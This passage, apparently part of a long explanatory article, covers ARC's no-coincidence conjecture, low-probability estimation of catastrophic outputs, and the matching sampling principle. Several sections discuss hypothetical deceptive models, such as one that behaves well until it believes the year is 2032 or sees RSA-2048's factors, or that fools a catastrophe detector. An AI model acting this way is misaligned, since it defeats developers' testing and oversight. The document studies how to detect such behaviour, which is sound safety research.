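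Deciding whether a circuit has P is also as hard as any question in coNP. Given any circuit D with *n* input bits and one output bit, one can build a reversible circuit that divides its input into three blocks of *n* bits, *x*, *y* and *z*, and flips every bit of *z* unless D(*x*) = 1. If *z* is all zeros, it stays that way only when D(*x*) = 1, so the new circuit has P exactly when D never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote gives this last step the wrong way round.) If the conjecture required V never to make a mistake, it would therefore be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists, and ARC, think is false.

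Condition 2 weakens the claim by letting V accept up to 1% of random circuits. V only has to accept whenever it is shown a structure that could plausibly produce P, rather than decide whether the circuit has P. Most random circuits have no such structure.

V will inevitably accept some circuits that lack P. Consider a circuit that leaves the first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n* with no visible pattern. If an input ends in *n* zeros, whether the output does too depends only on the input's middle *n* bits. Those bits have 2ⁿ possible values, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output. On average one value does, and the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. So about 37% of these circuits have P, and V must accept them. All anyone can say about them is that they leave the first *n* bits alone, which is equally true of the other 63%, so V accepts those as well.

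The limit on mistakes is needed because V could otherwise accept every circuit. Neyman called 99% "a kind-of lazy way" to avoid working out the right figure, and suspected that the conjecture would still hold if V could accept only an exponentially small fraction of random circuits. Under a stricter limit, V would have to check more thoroughly whether a structure could produce P.

### What would count for or against it

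The conjecture is either true or false, because it fixes the circuits, the property and the permitted error rate. ARC's list of properties for a heuristic estimator could not be proved false in this way, because some of them were informal and ARC could always weaken one and continue. ARC wrote that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and turn to other research.

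A refutation would have to show that every polynomial-time V breaks one of the two conditions. One commenter pointed out that this is hard to do by example, because anyone who proved that a family of circuits has P could give that proof to a verifier as π, and the family would no longer be a counterexample. Neyman agreed, but said someone might still prove that every V misses some circuit without identifying the circuit.

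Glauber De Bona observes in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) that refuting the conjecture would prove NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP, which would settle the most famous open problem in computer science. If NP equalled coNP, a verifier that made no mistakes would exist and the conjecture would be true.

ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and so cannot be proved from them, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by luck. The evidence is therefore likely to be indirect. A critic could refute the conjecture by assuming some other widely believed but unproved statement. A supporter could propose a particular V and invite people to find a circuit that defeats it. This would resemble the builder–breaker game, except that nobody would have to judge whether a counterexample was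 plausible. ARC thought it realistic to find such a V, which would also be a step towards formalising heuristic arguments. When ARC published the conjecture, however, it had not worked on the problem directly for some time.

ARC's own evidence is slight. Neyman reported that in experiments with small reversible circuits, those with property P had structure that made it immediately obvious why. He gave no figures, and acknowledged that this doesn't settle what happens in large circuits, where the reasons could be more complicated and harder to find.

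The conjecture could also be true for a reason unrelated to explanations, if some clever form of sampling let V succeed without useful advice. ARC would then want to revise it. ARC thought this more likely than a refutation on a technicality, so a refutation of the conjecture as stated would be stronger evidence against ARC's belief than a proof would be for it.

### Responses from theorists

Neyman wrote that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Neyman has a doctorate in the field and discussed the conjecture with a few professors who work in it. De Bona also leans toward thinking it is false, and argues that it may imply something much stronger.

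His method also runs V on a translated version of each circuit. A standard translation turns each circuit that V wrongly accepts into another circuit without P, and every other circuit into one with P. A new verifier accepts a circuit only if V accepts both versions. Circuits with P still pass. De Bona also assumes that V rejects at least some fixed fraction δ of the translations of circuits it wrongly accepts. Each round then multiplies the error rate by at most 1 − δ. If δ were 0.1, 44 rounds would reduce the error rate from 1% to less than 0.01%.

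The difficulty is that De Bona's bound on the verifier's running time grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Neyman replied that if the running time grew slowly enough, one could remove every mistake, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most theorists believe that NP ≠ coNP, so this would amount to a refutation. He thought it unlikely that anyone could easily show the equivalence.

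A few months before ARC published the conjecture, DeDeo (2024) raised a different objection, this one to Gowers's informal principle. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* points out that if NP ≠ coNP, a great many true logical statements have only extremely long proofs. If a good reason means a reasonably short proof, many true statements have no good reason, and the principle is at best a useful rule of thumb.

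ARC's reply to similar objections is that a reason may be a heuristic argument. DeDeo considers this reply and finds that it has a serious drawback for mathematicians, who have little use for a lemma they believe but cannot prove. The drawback is smaller for ARC, which wants estimates rather than theorems. But one commenter argued that the problem would return, because any system of heuristic arguments would have its own limits, as proof systems do. ARC has no general answer to this beyond the conjecture itself.

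### A version for neural networks

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random neural networks that could replace them in the conjecture. The networks' outputs for different inputs had to be nearly independent, because otherwise there is no simple way to say what would count as a coincidence.

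Their result depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function σ that a network applies to each number between layers. Suppose that the network is very wide, its weights are random, and their scale keeps the variance of each number at 1. If two inputs produce values with correlation *k* at one layer, the correlation at the next is

*c*₀ + *c*₁*k* + *c*₂*k*² + …,

where no coefficient is negative and they add up to 1. The first, *c*₀, is the square of the average of σ(*z*) divided by the average of σ(*z*)², where *z* is a standard normal variable. If the average of σ(*z*) is zero, *c*₀ is zero, and the correlation shrinks exponentially with depth. Otherwise it settles at a positive value.

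The common activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so its average is positive and *c*₀ is 1/π, about 0.32. After one ReLU layer, even unrelated inputs have correlated values, and with enough layers the network responds almost identically to all inputs. Subtracting ReLU's average, 1/√(2π) or about 0.4, solves the problem. The function tanh needs no correction because it is symmetric about zero.

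Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with *n* inputs, *n* outputs and a depth proportional to log *n*. The surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s makes every output negative. They say they are agnostic about whether this version is true.

As stated, however, the property is not rare. Each output is entirely negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average one input has such an output. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have the property by chance, and V cannot accept all of those while rejecting 99% of random networks. Restricting the property to the first half of the output numbers would fix this. The expected number of inputs violating it would then be 2^(n/2), so a network with no violations would be surprising.

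A more serious limitation is that Dunbar and Aaronson establish only polynomially small dependence for networks of practical width, whereas Gay and colleagues proved in 2025 that the outputs of random reversible circuits have exponentially small dependence. Dunbar and Aaronson's derivation also relies on an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width. And because the weights are random, their paper provides a baseline for judging whether a trained network is surprising, but does not show that anyone can explain one. Nobody appears to have proved or refuted either version of the conjecture since.

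### Obfuscation and watching training

The conjecture requires only that a suitable π exist, but ARC also needs a way to find it. Cryptography suggests that finding it may be impossible for someone who sees only the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that any program can be scrambled so that, roughly speaking, no efficient observer can learn more from the scrambled code than from the program's inputs and outputs. ARC's proof that nobody can efficiently defend general circuits against backdoors relies on this kind of obfuscation. Since a neural network is a program, its weights could, in the worst case, hide everything ARC wants to know.

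An obfuscated circuit with property P need not be a counterexample to the conjecture. The advice could consist of the original circuit, the reason it has P, and the random choices used to scramble it. V could repeat the scrambling, check that this produces the obfuscated circuit, and then evaluate the original. Whoever scrambled the circuit could easily write down this advice, but someone with only the obfuscated circuit could not efficiently work it out.

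ARC hopes that watching training offers a similar advantage. In his 2026 account on ARC's website, Michael Winer describes a process that records each new structure as training adds it to the weights and puts it into the estimator's advice. In his example, a model learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. If the advice contains the same fact, the estimated risk of catastrophe should take into account a plan that depends on it. Winer thinks extracting all such facts from the finished model is completely infeasible, but that extracting them during training is likely possible.

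The argument from cryptography shows that some finished networks would defeat any efficient inspection, though not that ordinary training produces them. The argument for using the record of training is weaker. Nobody has shown that the changes made by gradient descent are easier to interpret than the final weights, and a network might learn a single fact through thousands of small updates that mean little individually. If ARC is right that the record of training is necessary, a regulator or customer who receives only the finished weights could not apply the method, and would have to rely on the developer to have watched the training and reported it honestly.

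## The matching sampling principle

ARC wants explanations of neural networks mainly to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. The no-coincidence conjecture would not be enough even if it were true, because its verifier only accepts or rejects a circuit and produces no estimate. In 2025 ARC adopted the matching sampling principle (MSP) as a standard for such estimates. Under this principle, an algorithm given a good explanation of a network should estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could with the same amount of computation.

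### Catastrophes too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts from a simple plan for aligning a model. Developers build a catastrophe detector, perhaps from several language models that investigate each output together. They then search for input distributions on which the detector reports a catastrophe as often as possible, while training the model to make such reports as rare as possible. A clever model might fool the detector, which ARC hopes to prevent through anomaly detection. The plan also requires estimating how often catastrophes happen on each distribution, which sampling cannot do when they are very rare. Existing methods look for inputs that cause a catastrophe, but ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

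A tiny probability of failure can matter because a model may handle far more inputs in use than in testing, so that even a one-in-a-billion failure eventually happens. Circumstances may also change, making a rare input common. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model would probably notice inconsistencies. They could instead choose details such as the president's name at random. A wide enough distribution might contain a combination that would convince the model, though testers would not know which one. If an estimator could detect the resulting small probability of bad behavior, developers could train the model to lower that estimate without ever finding the input.

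Suppose the model misbehaves only if three details all look right, and each does so on one input in a million. In ARC's earlier example, the three conditions are independent, and knowing this structure reduces the number of runs needed from about 10¹⁸ to about 3 million. But if a single underlying fact made all three conditions hold together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ would be too low by a factor of a trillion. This mistake is likely with a model that looks for evidence of the date, since the arrival of 2032 would satisfy every check at once.

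### The 2024 experiment

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several estimation methods on small transformers with one, two and four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) was one particular token. They drew inputs from eight distributions in which every token is independent of the others, such as random hexadecimal digits or random fragments of Python code ending in a colon.

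For each distribution, the researchers chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found these probabilities by running each model on about 4 billion inputs. They limited each method they tested to the computation needed for about 65,000 runs, so simple sampling would rarely produce the target token.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two types of method. Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the target token more common, then corrects for the change by multiplying each result by the input's original probability and dividing by its new one. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target token.

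| Method | Type | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) | Importance sampling | Raises the probability of each input token that seems to favour the target, one position at a time |
| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) | Importance sampling | Takes a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those that give the target a high score |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) | Activation extrapolation | Splits each activation before the output into two parts and treats the parts as independent |
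| Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) | Activation extrapolation | Fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score |

QLD is the closest to ARC's theory because it presumes independence. It splits each of *n* recorded activations into parts *a* and *b* and can pair any *a* with any *b*, which gives *n*² artificial activations. With 65,000 recorded activations, that is about 4 billion combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

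Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss, which is *r* − ln *r* − 1, where *r* is the true probability divided by the estimate. (ARC's blog post about the experiment inverts this ratio.) An exact estimate scores 0, an estimate ten times too low scores about 6.7, and an estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve.

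Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, which did better than GLD. GLD was barely better than a well-chosen constant estimate. ITGIS did best on smaller models and MHIS on larger ones, perhaps because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Results varied a fair amount between distributions.

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* nevertheless argues for continuing with activation extrapolation. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function with a 256-bit output. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. The paper also argues that training a model against an importance sampling estimate is essentially ordinary adversarial training,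 since it requires finding the bad inputs.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether a deep understanding of a network would help. QLD uses only the last layer, and the importance sampling methods also use some internal information (gradients). Hilton called the division into white-box and black-box methods "a little bit arbitrary". The setting was also artificial, because real inputs do not consist of independent tokens and a developer could block a dangerous token with a filter.

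### Later work on rare outputs

The 2024 ranking does not hold under every scoring method. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and distributions but objected to the fitted curve, because fitting it requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real model. Their loss stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Scoring without the curve showed that importance sampling often estimates zero for the rarest tokens.

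Their own method searches for activations instead of inputs. It draws a population of activations from a fitted distribution, discards those furthest from producing the target token, and replaces them with altered copies of the rest. It repeats this with a rising threshold until the activations produce the target token, then multiplies the fractions kept in each round to estimate the token's probability. If half were kept in each of 20 rounds, the estimate would be about one in a million.

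When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the three methods it was compared with (ITGIS, MHIS and QLD) on the one- and four-layer models, and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor might prefer that bias, but it would also cause more false alarms. The true probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens, since an event with probability one in a billion happens only about four times in 4 billion runs.

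Neither QLD nor Parulekar and Liu's method would be mechanistic under ARC's current definition, because both rely on a distribution fitted to sampled activations. Other researchers have also mostly improved sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model to make harmful answers to a given question more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

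### Matolcsi's objections to low probability estimation

In *Low Probability Estimation*, the third post in his series on ARC's plans, David Matolcsi calls the 2024 experiment a negative result for ARC's methods. He also argues that some of the obstacles lie outside the model. Suppose that an AI system behaves catastrophically only if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary. Testers run 10,000 prompts and see each property twice. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. How often they occur together depends on the people who write prompts, so nobody can calculate it from the model's weights.

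ARC replied that its estimates only need to be as good as the information the model has learned. If the model's weights reflect a connection between unkindness and untruthfulness, an explanation should include it. Matolcsi thought this reasonable but saw little practical use in it, because a model has usually learned nothing about how often something will trigger its odd behaviour.

Michael Winer offers a partial answer in his personal account on the Alignment Research Center's website. He thinks it is safe to learn about the inputs from samples because, barring deliberate tampering with the data, nothing has optimised them to fool developers, whereas gradient descent may have optimised the model to do so. For example, if the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output over that distribution.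 This is more accurate than running the model on the same samples and averaging. However, this method depends on a good general description of the inputs, and seeing each property twice gives almost no information about how often all three occur together.

Developers might not need the estimates to be real probabilities. They could use them only as a training signal, by searching for input distributions with high estimates and changing the model until the estimates fall. Matolcsi considered this promising and thought researchers could already study it with much simpler tools. But he doubted that an attacker who didn't know any particular input that makes the model misbehave could describe a distribution of realistic inputs on which it might. He also shared ARC's concern that training might exploit errors in the estimates.

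Matolcsi's hardest case is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Any distribution that developers could build in advance would give the correct factors an astronomically low probability. The estimated risk would therefore also be astronomically low, and training against it would have almost no effect. Hilton suggested that developers might specify a distribution they cannot sample from, such as one over all inputs whose hash is a long string of zeros. Matolcsi knew of no proposed method that handles the RSA-2048 case.

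Matolcsi also doubted that anyone could estimate such probabilities for realistic behaviour. His example was the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you", which it could do in a great many unlikely ways. ARC usually answered that it need only know the probability as well as the model does, but after a year at ARC, he could not explain what this meant. If it meant extracting a probability that a scheming model uses in its planning, he thought the problem was the same as ELK.

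He wrote this before ARC published the MSP. The principle replaces "as well as the model knows" with "as well as sampling", a standard researchers can measure, but it does not show that anyone can answer the question about ChatGPT.

### The principle step by step

Let *M* be an architecture, meaning the arrangement of a network's layers, and let θ be a list of weights for it. Together they define a function M_θ that maps a string of *n* bits to a number. For a safety application, this function would include the catastrophe detector. The input bits are uniformly random, but a generative model at the front of the network could turn them into realistic data, such as pictures of animals.

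The Alignment Research Center's first version of the principle makes these claims:

1. For every architecture *M*, there is an estimator G_M.
2. For every list of weights θ, there is an advice string π whose length is at most proportional to the length of θ.
3. For every tolerance ε greater than 0, the estimator takes θ, π and ε and returns an estimate that meets three conditions:
   - **Time.** It takes at most a constant multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network.
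   - **Error.** (G_M(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(*x*)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(*x*)], where E is the average over random inputs *x* and Var is the variance.
   - **Method.** It is mechanistic.

The limits on time and error come from random sampling. Averaging the outputs of *k* random runs gives an expected squared error of Var/*k*. With *k* = 1/ε², this is ε² Var, the right-hand side of the inequality. If ε is 0.01, the estimator can take as long as about 10,000 runs. For a network that outputs 0 or 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25 and the permitted squared error is 0.000025, so the error can be at most 0.005.

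The same estimator has to work for every list of weights, so anything specific to one network has to go into π, and the same π has to work for every tolerance. ARC limits the length of π partly because it hopes to learn this advice during training, when a much longer string would be too slow to update. ARC also believes that an object with far more structure than its own length could describe would be an outrageous coincidence.

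Without the third condition, which requires the estimator to be mechanistic, the principle would be trivially true, because the estimator could ignore π and average 1/ε² random runs.

### When the advice states the answer

ARC acknowledges that its first version of the principle does not quite make sense. For each θ, the network's average output is a single number, so π could just contain that number and the estimator could copy it. This would meet the limits on time and error without explaining anything.

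ARC's repair is to ask about many averages. The network now takes two inputs, a context *c* and the random string *x*, and the estimator has to estimate the average over *x* for a randomly chosen *c*. For example, *c* might be the first half of a message and *x* the second. The error condition becomes

E_c[(G_M(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[M_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(*c*, *x*)]],

where E_c is the average over contexts and E_x and Var_x are the average and variance over *x* for a given context.

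The advice has to be the same for every context. If *c* has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different answers, too many to list in a string about as long as the weights. Advice can still contain the answer for a network that ignores its context, but such cases are not enough to make the principle true, because it covers every architecture.

The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts. If *c* could be any computer program, an estimator that had to be accurate for every *c* would need to predict arbitrary programs without any advice about them, which ARC considers too demanding. Requiring only average accuracy means that the estimate may be badly wrong for some contexts. If the permitted average squared error is 0.000025, the estimate could be off by 1 for one context in 40,000, provided it is exact for all the others.

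The same notation covers the problems that ARC has found easiest. If the weights are the context, θ is empty and the estimator gets no advice. It then has to do well only on average over random weights, a setting Winer calls the average-case MSP.

### Finding the advice during training

Like the no-coincidence conjecture, the principle so far is only a claim that good advice exists. The "train and explain" version adds a limit on the computation needed to find it.

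A training algorithm *T* takes a random seed *s*, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and produces weights *T*(*s*). For every *T*, there must be an explaining algorithm *E* that takes the same seed and produces advice *E*(*s*) in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The estimator receives both *T*(*s*) and *E*(*s*). Its error, averaged over training seeds as well as contexts, must again be no larger than the average error of sampling.

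With the same seed, *E* can follow the whole training process, as ARC's plan to monitor training requires. ARC remarks that if finding the advice cost as much as training the model, the total cost would double, which it considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. The earlier version with contexts is the special case in which *T* and *E* have unlimited time, so *T* can choose the worst possible weights and *E* the most helpful advice.

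Because this version also averages over seeds, an estimator can satisfy it and still fail on a few training runs. A developer who trains one very large model would have to hope that its training run was not one of them.

ARC describes some further versions:

| Version | What changes | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| No tolerance | ε is fixed at 1, and the architecture itself runs the network on *m* inputs and averages the outputs | Almost the same principle, provided that one estimator works for every *m* |
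| Universal program | θ is any computer program, which must stop after a million steps | One estimator would be enough for every architecture |
| Random programs | The program is the context and there is no advice | The estimator would have to find structure by itself |
| Checkable advice | The estimator has to verify the advice, and gets more time in proportion to the number of weights | A network with a billion weights would allow a billion times as much computation |

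ARC prefers not to require checkable advice, partly because the extra computation would be infeasible in practice and partly because some facts cannot be verified quickly. Suppose that a training algorithm tries a huge number of random networks and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from what its structure suggests. An explaining algorithm with access to the training process could output advice that the network is an outlier, but could not give a short proof, so the estimator would have to rely on this advice without checking it.

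ARC's rough idea is to construct advice by compressing the program, an approach Winer also favours. If a program has a much shorter description that is equally fast, that description would be the advice π. Otherwise, the estimator would need no advice. This depends on the hope that any structure capable of misleading an estimator also makes the program compressible. ARC does not know whether an explaining algorithm could find the compression during training.

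### What "mechanistic" means

ARC explains "mechanistic" with an example. Suppose that the advice contains a simple argument that a network's average output is 0, and nothing else about its structure. The estimator runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and every output is 1. Random sampling would estimate the average as 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ if *n* is 100. Nothing in the advice connects the 100 inputs to the others, so its estimate for every other input stays at 0.

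If the network outputs 1 on every input, this answer is almost as wrong as it could be. ARC accepts this error because it believes such a network would have a short explanation, and the MSP requires accuracy only when the estimator has a good explanation. Without one, the estimator should not guess that unseen inputs resemble those it has seen, even when that guess would be right.

Hilton described the difference as one between deductive and inductive reasoning, terms ARC had used in 2022. In Winer's account, the same rule applies to every part of a network. If two neurons vary together on 100 sampled inputs, one may not conclude that they are correlated in general, even if the samples come from a mechanistically calculated distribution.

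The rule allows randomness. Winer returns to the question of whether numbers below 2³⁰ have an even or odd number of prime factors, scoring each number +1 for even and −1 for odd. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers chosen at random, and 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of +40. A sampler would estimate the average score of all the numbers as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator that presumes the scores are independent and average zero would estimate 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Both did the same calculations on the same numbers and differ only in what they conclude about the unchecked ones.

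This makes it hard to define the boundary by the type of computation alone. ARC's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but ARC says this is not entirely correct. By that rule, Winer's estimator would not count as mechanistic if it chose its numbers at random, although he considers it valid.

Winer also thinks of a mechanistic method as one that breaks a frightening object into pieces that cannot combine to cause harm. Looking at a network one neuron at a time would not be enough, since deception would depend on how the neurons interact. The pieces have to be both simple and independent, which is why ARC makes many of its estimates by adding up terms it has no reason to think are correlated.

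### A network with 1,024 random answers

One example shows how an estimator can use the same budget as sampling without making the same assumption. A circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1, but only the first 10 bits affect the output. The output for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings of those bits is effectively a coin toss, and 49% of the outputs happen to be 1.

The advice should specify that only the first 10 bits matter. It should not include the 49% figure, because nothing in the circuit's structure explains it. With enough time, the estimator can run the circuit once for each setting of those bits and compute the exact average. With less time, it should check as many settings as it can and count each of the others as 1/2.

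Suppose it has time for 512. The checked half contributes no error. Each unchecked output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its squared distance from 1/2 is 0.25. There are 512 of these, and the average divides by 1,024, so the expected squared error is

512 × 0.25 / 1,024² ≈ 0.00012.

A sampler draws 512 inputs at random from all 2¹⁰⁰, without using the fact that only 10 bits matter. It therefore repeats some settings of those bits and misses others, as if it were drawing from the 1,024 possible settings with replacement. Its expected squared error is about 0.25/512 ≈ 0.00049, which is four times as large. Its typical error is about 0.022, compared with 0.011.

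| Runs | Squared error with the advice | Squared error of sampling | Sampling error ÷ error with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.00024 | 0.00781 | 33 |
| 128 | 0.00021 | 0.00195 | 9 |
| 512 | 0.00012 | 0.00049 | 4 |
| 896 | 0.00003 | 0.00028 | 9 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0.00024 | Unlimited |

In this example, sampling comes closest to the estimator's accuracy at a budget of 512 runs. With a smaller budget, knowing that the outputs are coin tosses already gives a good estimate, and with a larger one the estimator can check nearly everything.

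ARC aims only to match sampling because it expects that for many networks there is some range of tolerances in which the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling. A fourfold advantage is also easy to lose, because reading and using the advice takes time, and the principle allows the estimator any constant multiple of sampling's time. A requirement to beat sampling by a wide margin for every network and tolerance would therefore fail on cases as simple as this one. Hilton added that the strongest forms of the conjecture would require a mechanistic method to outperform any sampling method, including importance sampling.

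### What the standard would guarantee

Hilton likes the MSP because it judges an explanation by something useful, whether it allows accurate estimates with little compute. ARC had earlier tried to score explanations by bits of surprise, but he had trouble saying why an explanation should have that particular property. The MSP also gives ARC a benchmark it didn't have before, because for a particular architecture, researchers can use experiments or proofs to check whether a method does as well as sampling.

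The general principle is harder to test. Hilton said that ARC's researchers can confidently classify most methods as mechanistic or not, with very few borderline cases remaining, but that they could not yet write down a definition for others to apply. If somebody proposed an estimator that matched sampling for every network, ARC would have to judge whether it was mechanistic. Anyone trying to prove that no such estimator exists would first have to specify which algorithms the proof ruled out. The no-coincidence conjecture does not have this problem, since anyone can determine what would make it false. ARC calls the MSP a "semi-formalization", which seems fair.

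The error limit is also weak for the rare events that motivated it. If the probability of a catastrophe is *p*, the variance of the detector's output is about *p*. An estimate of 0 has a squared error of *p*², which is within the limit of ε²*p* whenever *p* is smaller than ε². So an estimator can return zero for any event too rare to appear in the sample and still match sampling. For the three independent conditions, with a budget of 3 million runs, it could also return a probability more than 500,000 times too high. An estimator that only just satisfied the MSP would therefore be no better than sampling at detecting a deceptive model.

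ARC expects a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on trained networks, at least unless the tolerance is tiny, because trained networks have a great deal of structure to exploit. The example of the three conditions shows how large the gain could be. But the gain does not follow from the MSP, because a limit on the worst error does not determine how small the error is elsewhere. For example, sampling itself matches sampling on every network and gains nothing from structure. ARC's expectation therefore relies on the estimator being mechanistic, a requirement that nobody has defined.

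There is still a reasonable argument for the expectation. A mechanistic estimator cannot generalise from examples without a reason, so it can match sampling on a highly structured network only by using the structure. Doing so gives it information that sampling does not provide. How much this helps would depend on the network. If a network had memorised millions of unrelated facts, for instance, the estimator might have to check them one at a time, much as it checks the 1,024 settings.

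Hilton said in October 2025 that ARC had not demonstrated the principle in realistic transformers, because a mechanistic algorithm has to find and exploit all of the structure in a trained model, and there is a lot of it. ARC therefore began with networks whose weights are random. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares this to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step, from random networks to trained ones, to be much more difficult.

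## Results measured against sampling, 2025–2026

When ARC published the matching sampling principle in November 2025, it also announced results it described as "not yet ready for publication" on random half-spaces, networks with random weights and networks with one trained layer. The first two have since appeared, one as working notes and the other as a full paper. In each case ARC averages an estimator's squared error over random instances of the problem and compares it with the error of random sampling using the same amount of computation.

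### Random half-spaces and other random products

The Alignment Research Center set out to estimate the probability that a random point in *n*-dimensional space lies in all of *k* random half-spaces. A random direction defines each half-space, which contains every point on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. For a one-layer network with random weights, this is the probability that all *k* neurons are active at once.

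Each half-space contains half of all points, so presuming independence gives 1/2ᵏ as the fraction of points in all k half-spaces. This is slightly wrong because random directions are rarely exactly perpendicular. Two half-spaces share a quarter of the space when their directions are perpendicular, but about 27.8% when their directions are 80 degrees apart.

A sampler would draw 1/ε² random points and count how many lie in all *k* half-spaces. ARC's estimator uses polynomials instead of sampled points. It represents each half-space by a function that equals 1 inside and 0 outside, so the product of all *k* functions is 1 only where the half-spaces all overlap. It starts with the constant 1, multiplies in one function at a time, and after each step replaces the result with the closest low-degree polynomial. It then calculates the final polynomial's average exactly.

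A polynomial of degree *d* in *n* variables has roughly *n*ᵈ coefficients, and ARC uses the largest *d* for which *n*ᵈ is at most 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, with a budget of 10,000 samples, *d* is 2. The hard part was making each step fast enough, which ARC did by building the polynomials from Hermite polynomials, which suit the normal distribution.

ARC calls this type of algorithm a deduction–projection estimator. It alternates between an exact step and a simplification that keeps the calculation from growing out of control. ARC's May 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains how to choose what to discard in the simplification. Partway through, the estimator holds the product of the functions so far and still has to multiply it by the rest. It needs only enough information about that product to get the final average right. The remaining functions are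 random, but their distribution is known, so one can work out beforehand which features of the partial product are likely to matter most and keep those.

The same approach applies to other products of random functions, such as #3-SAT, the problem of counting the ways to set true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause requires at least one of three conditions, so a random setting satisfies it with probability 7/8. With 20 variables and 80 clauses, treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of 2²⁰ × (7/8)⁸⁰, or about 24 solutions. The true number varies between lists because clauses share variables, and ARC's estimator accounts for this.

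In 2025 ARC also listed the permanent of a random table of 1s and −1s among the problems it had solved. By 2026 it had realised that matching sampling on this problem is trivial. The permanent of a 20 × 20 table is the sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, each equally likely to be 1 or −1 and uncorrelated with the others. Their average is therefore almost exactly 0, so always guessing 0 beats any feasible amount of sampling. ARC turned to the harder case of tables of 0s and 1s, where it has not yet matched sampling. For half-spaces and #3-SAT it reports roughly matching or beating sampling "up to logarithmic factors". This is slightly weaker than the principle, which allows only a constant factor.

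The evidence for these claims is a set of notes that ARC had been using internally. ARC hopes to write a paper but says it may not do so for some time. The method also depends on symmetry, since ARC could work out which features to keep only when the functions and distributions were simple enough. ARC has a solution for only a special case of half-spaces whose directions come from a skewed normal distribution, and none for half-spaces that a learning algorithm has adjusted.

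One of the notes, by Michael Winer, goes a little beyond purely random problems. It covers functions that can be written as a short weighted sum of products of their inputs, where the signs of the weights are random but an opponent may choose their sizes.

### Random multilayer perceptrons

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies an activation function, such as ReLU, to each result. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, published ARC's most complete result so far. (The first author is Wilson Wu. Gabriel Wu ran the earlier experiment on rare outputs.)

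The networks have *L* hidden layers of *n* neurons each. The weights are independent normal draws with variance 2/*n*, and the inputs are standard normal. The task is to estimate the average outputs of one particular network over these inputs, given its weights. Most theory of random networks instead fixes an input and averages over the choice of weights. One run of a network takes about *n*² operations per layer, so for a fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach an error of ε.

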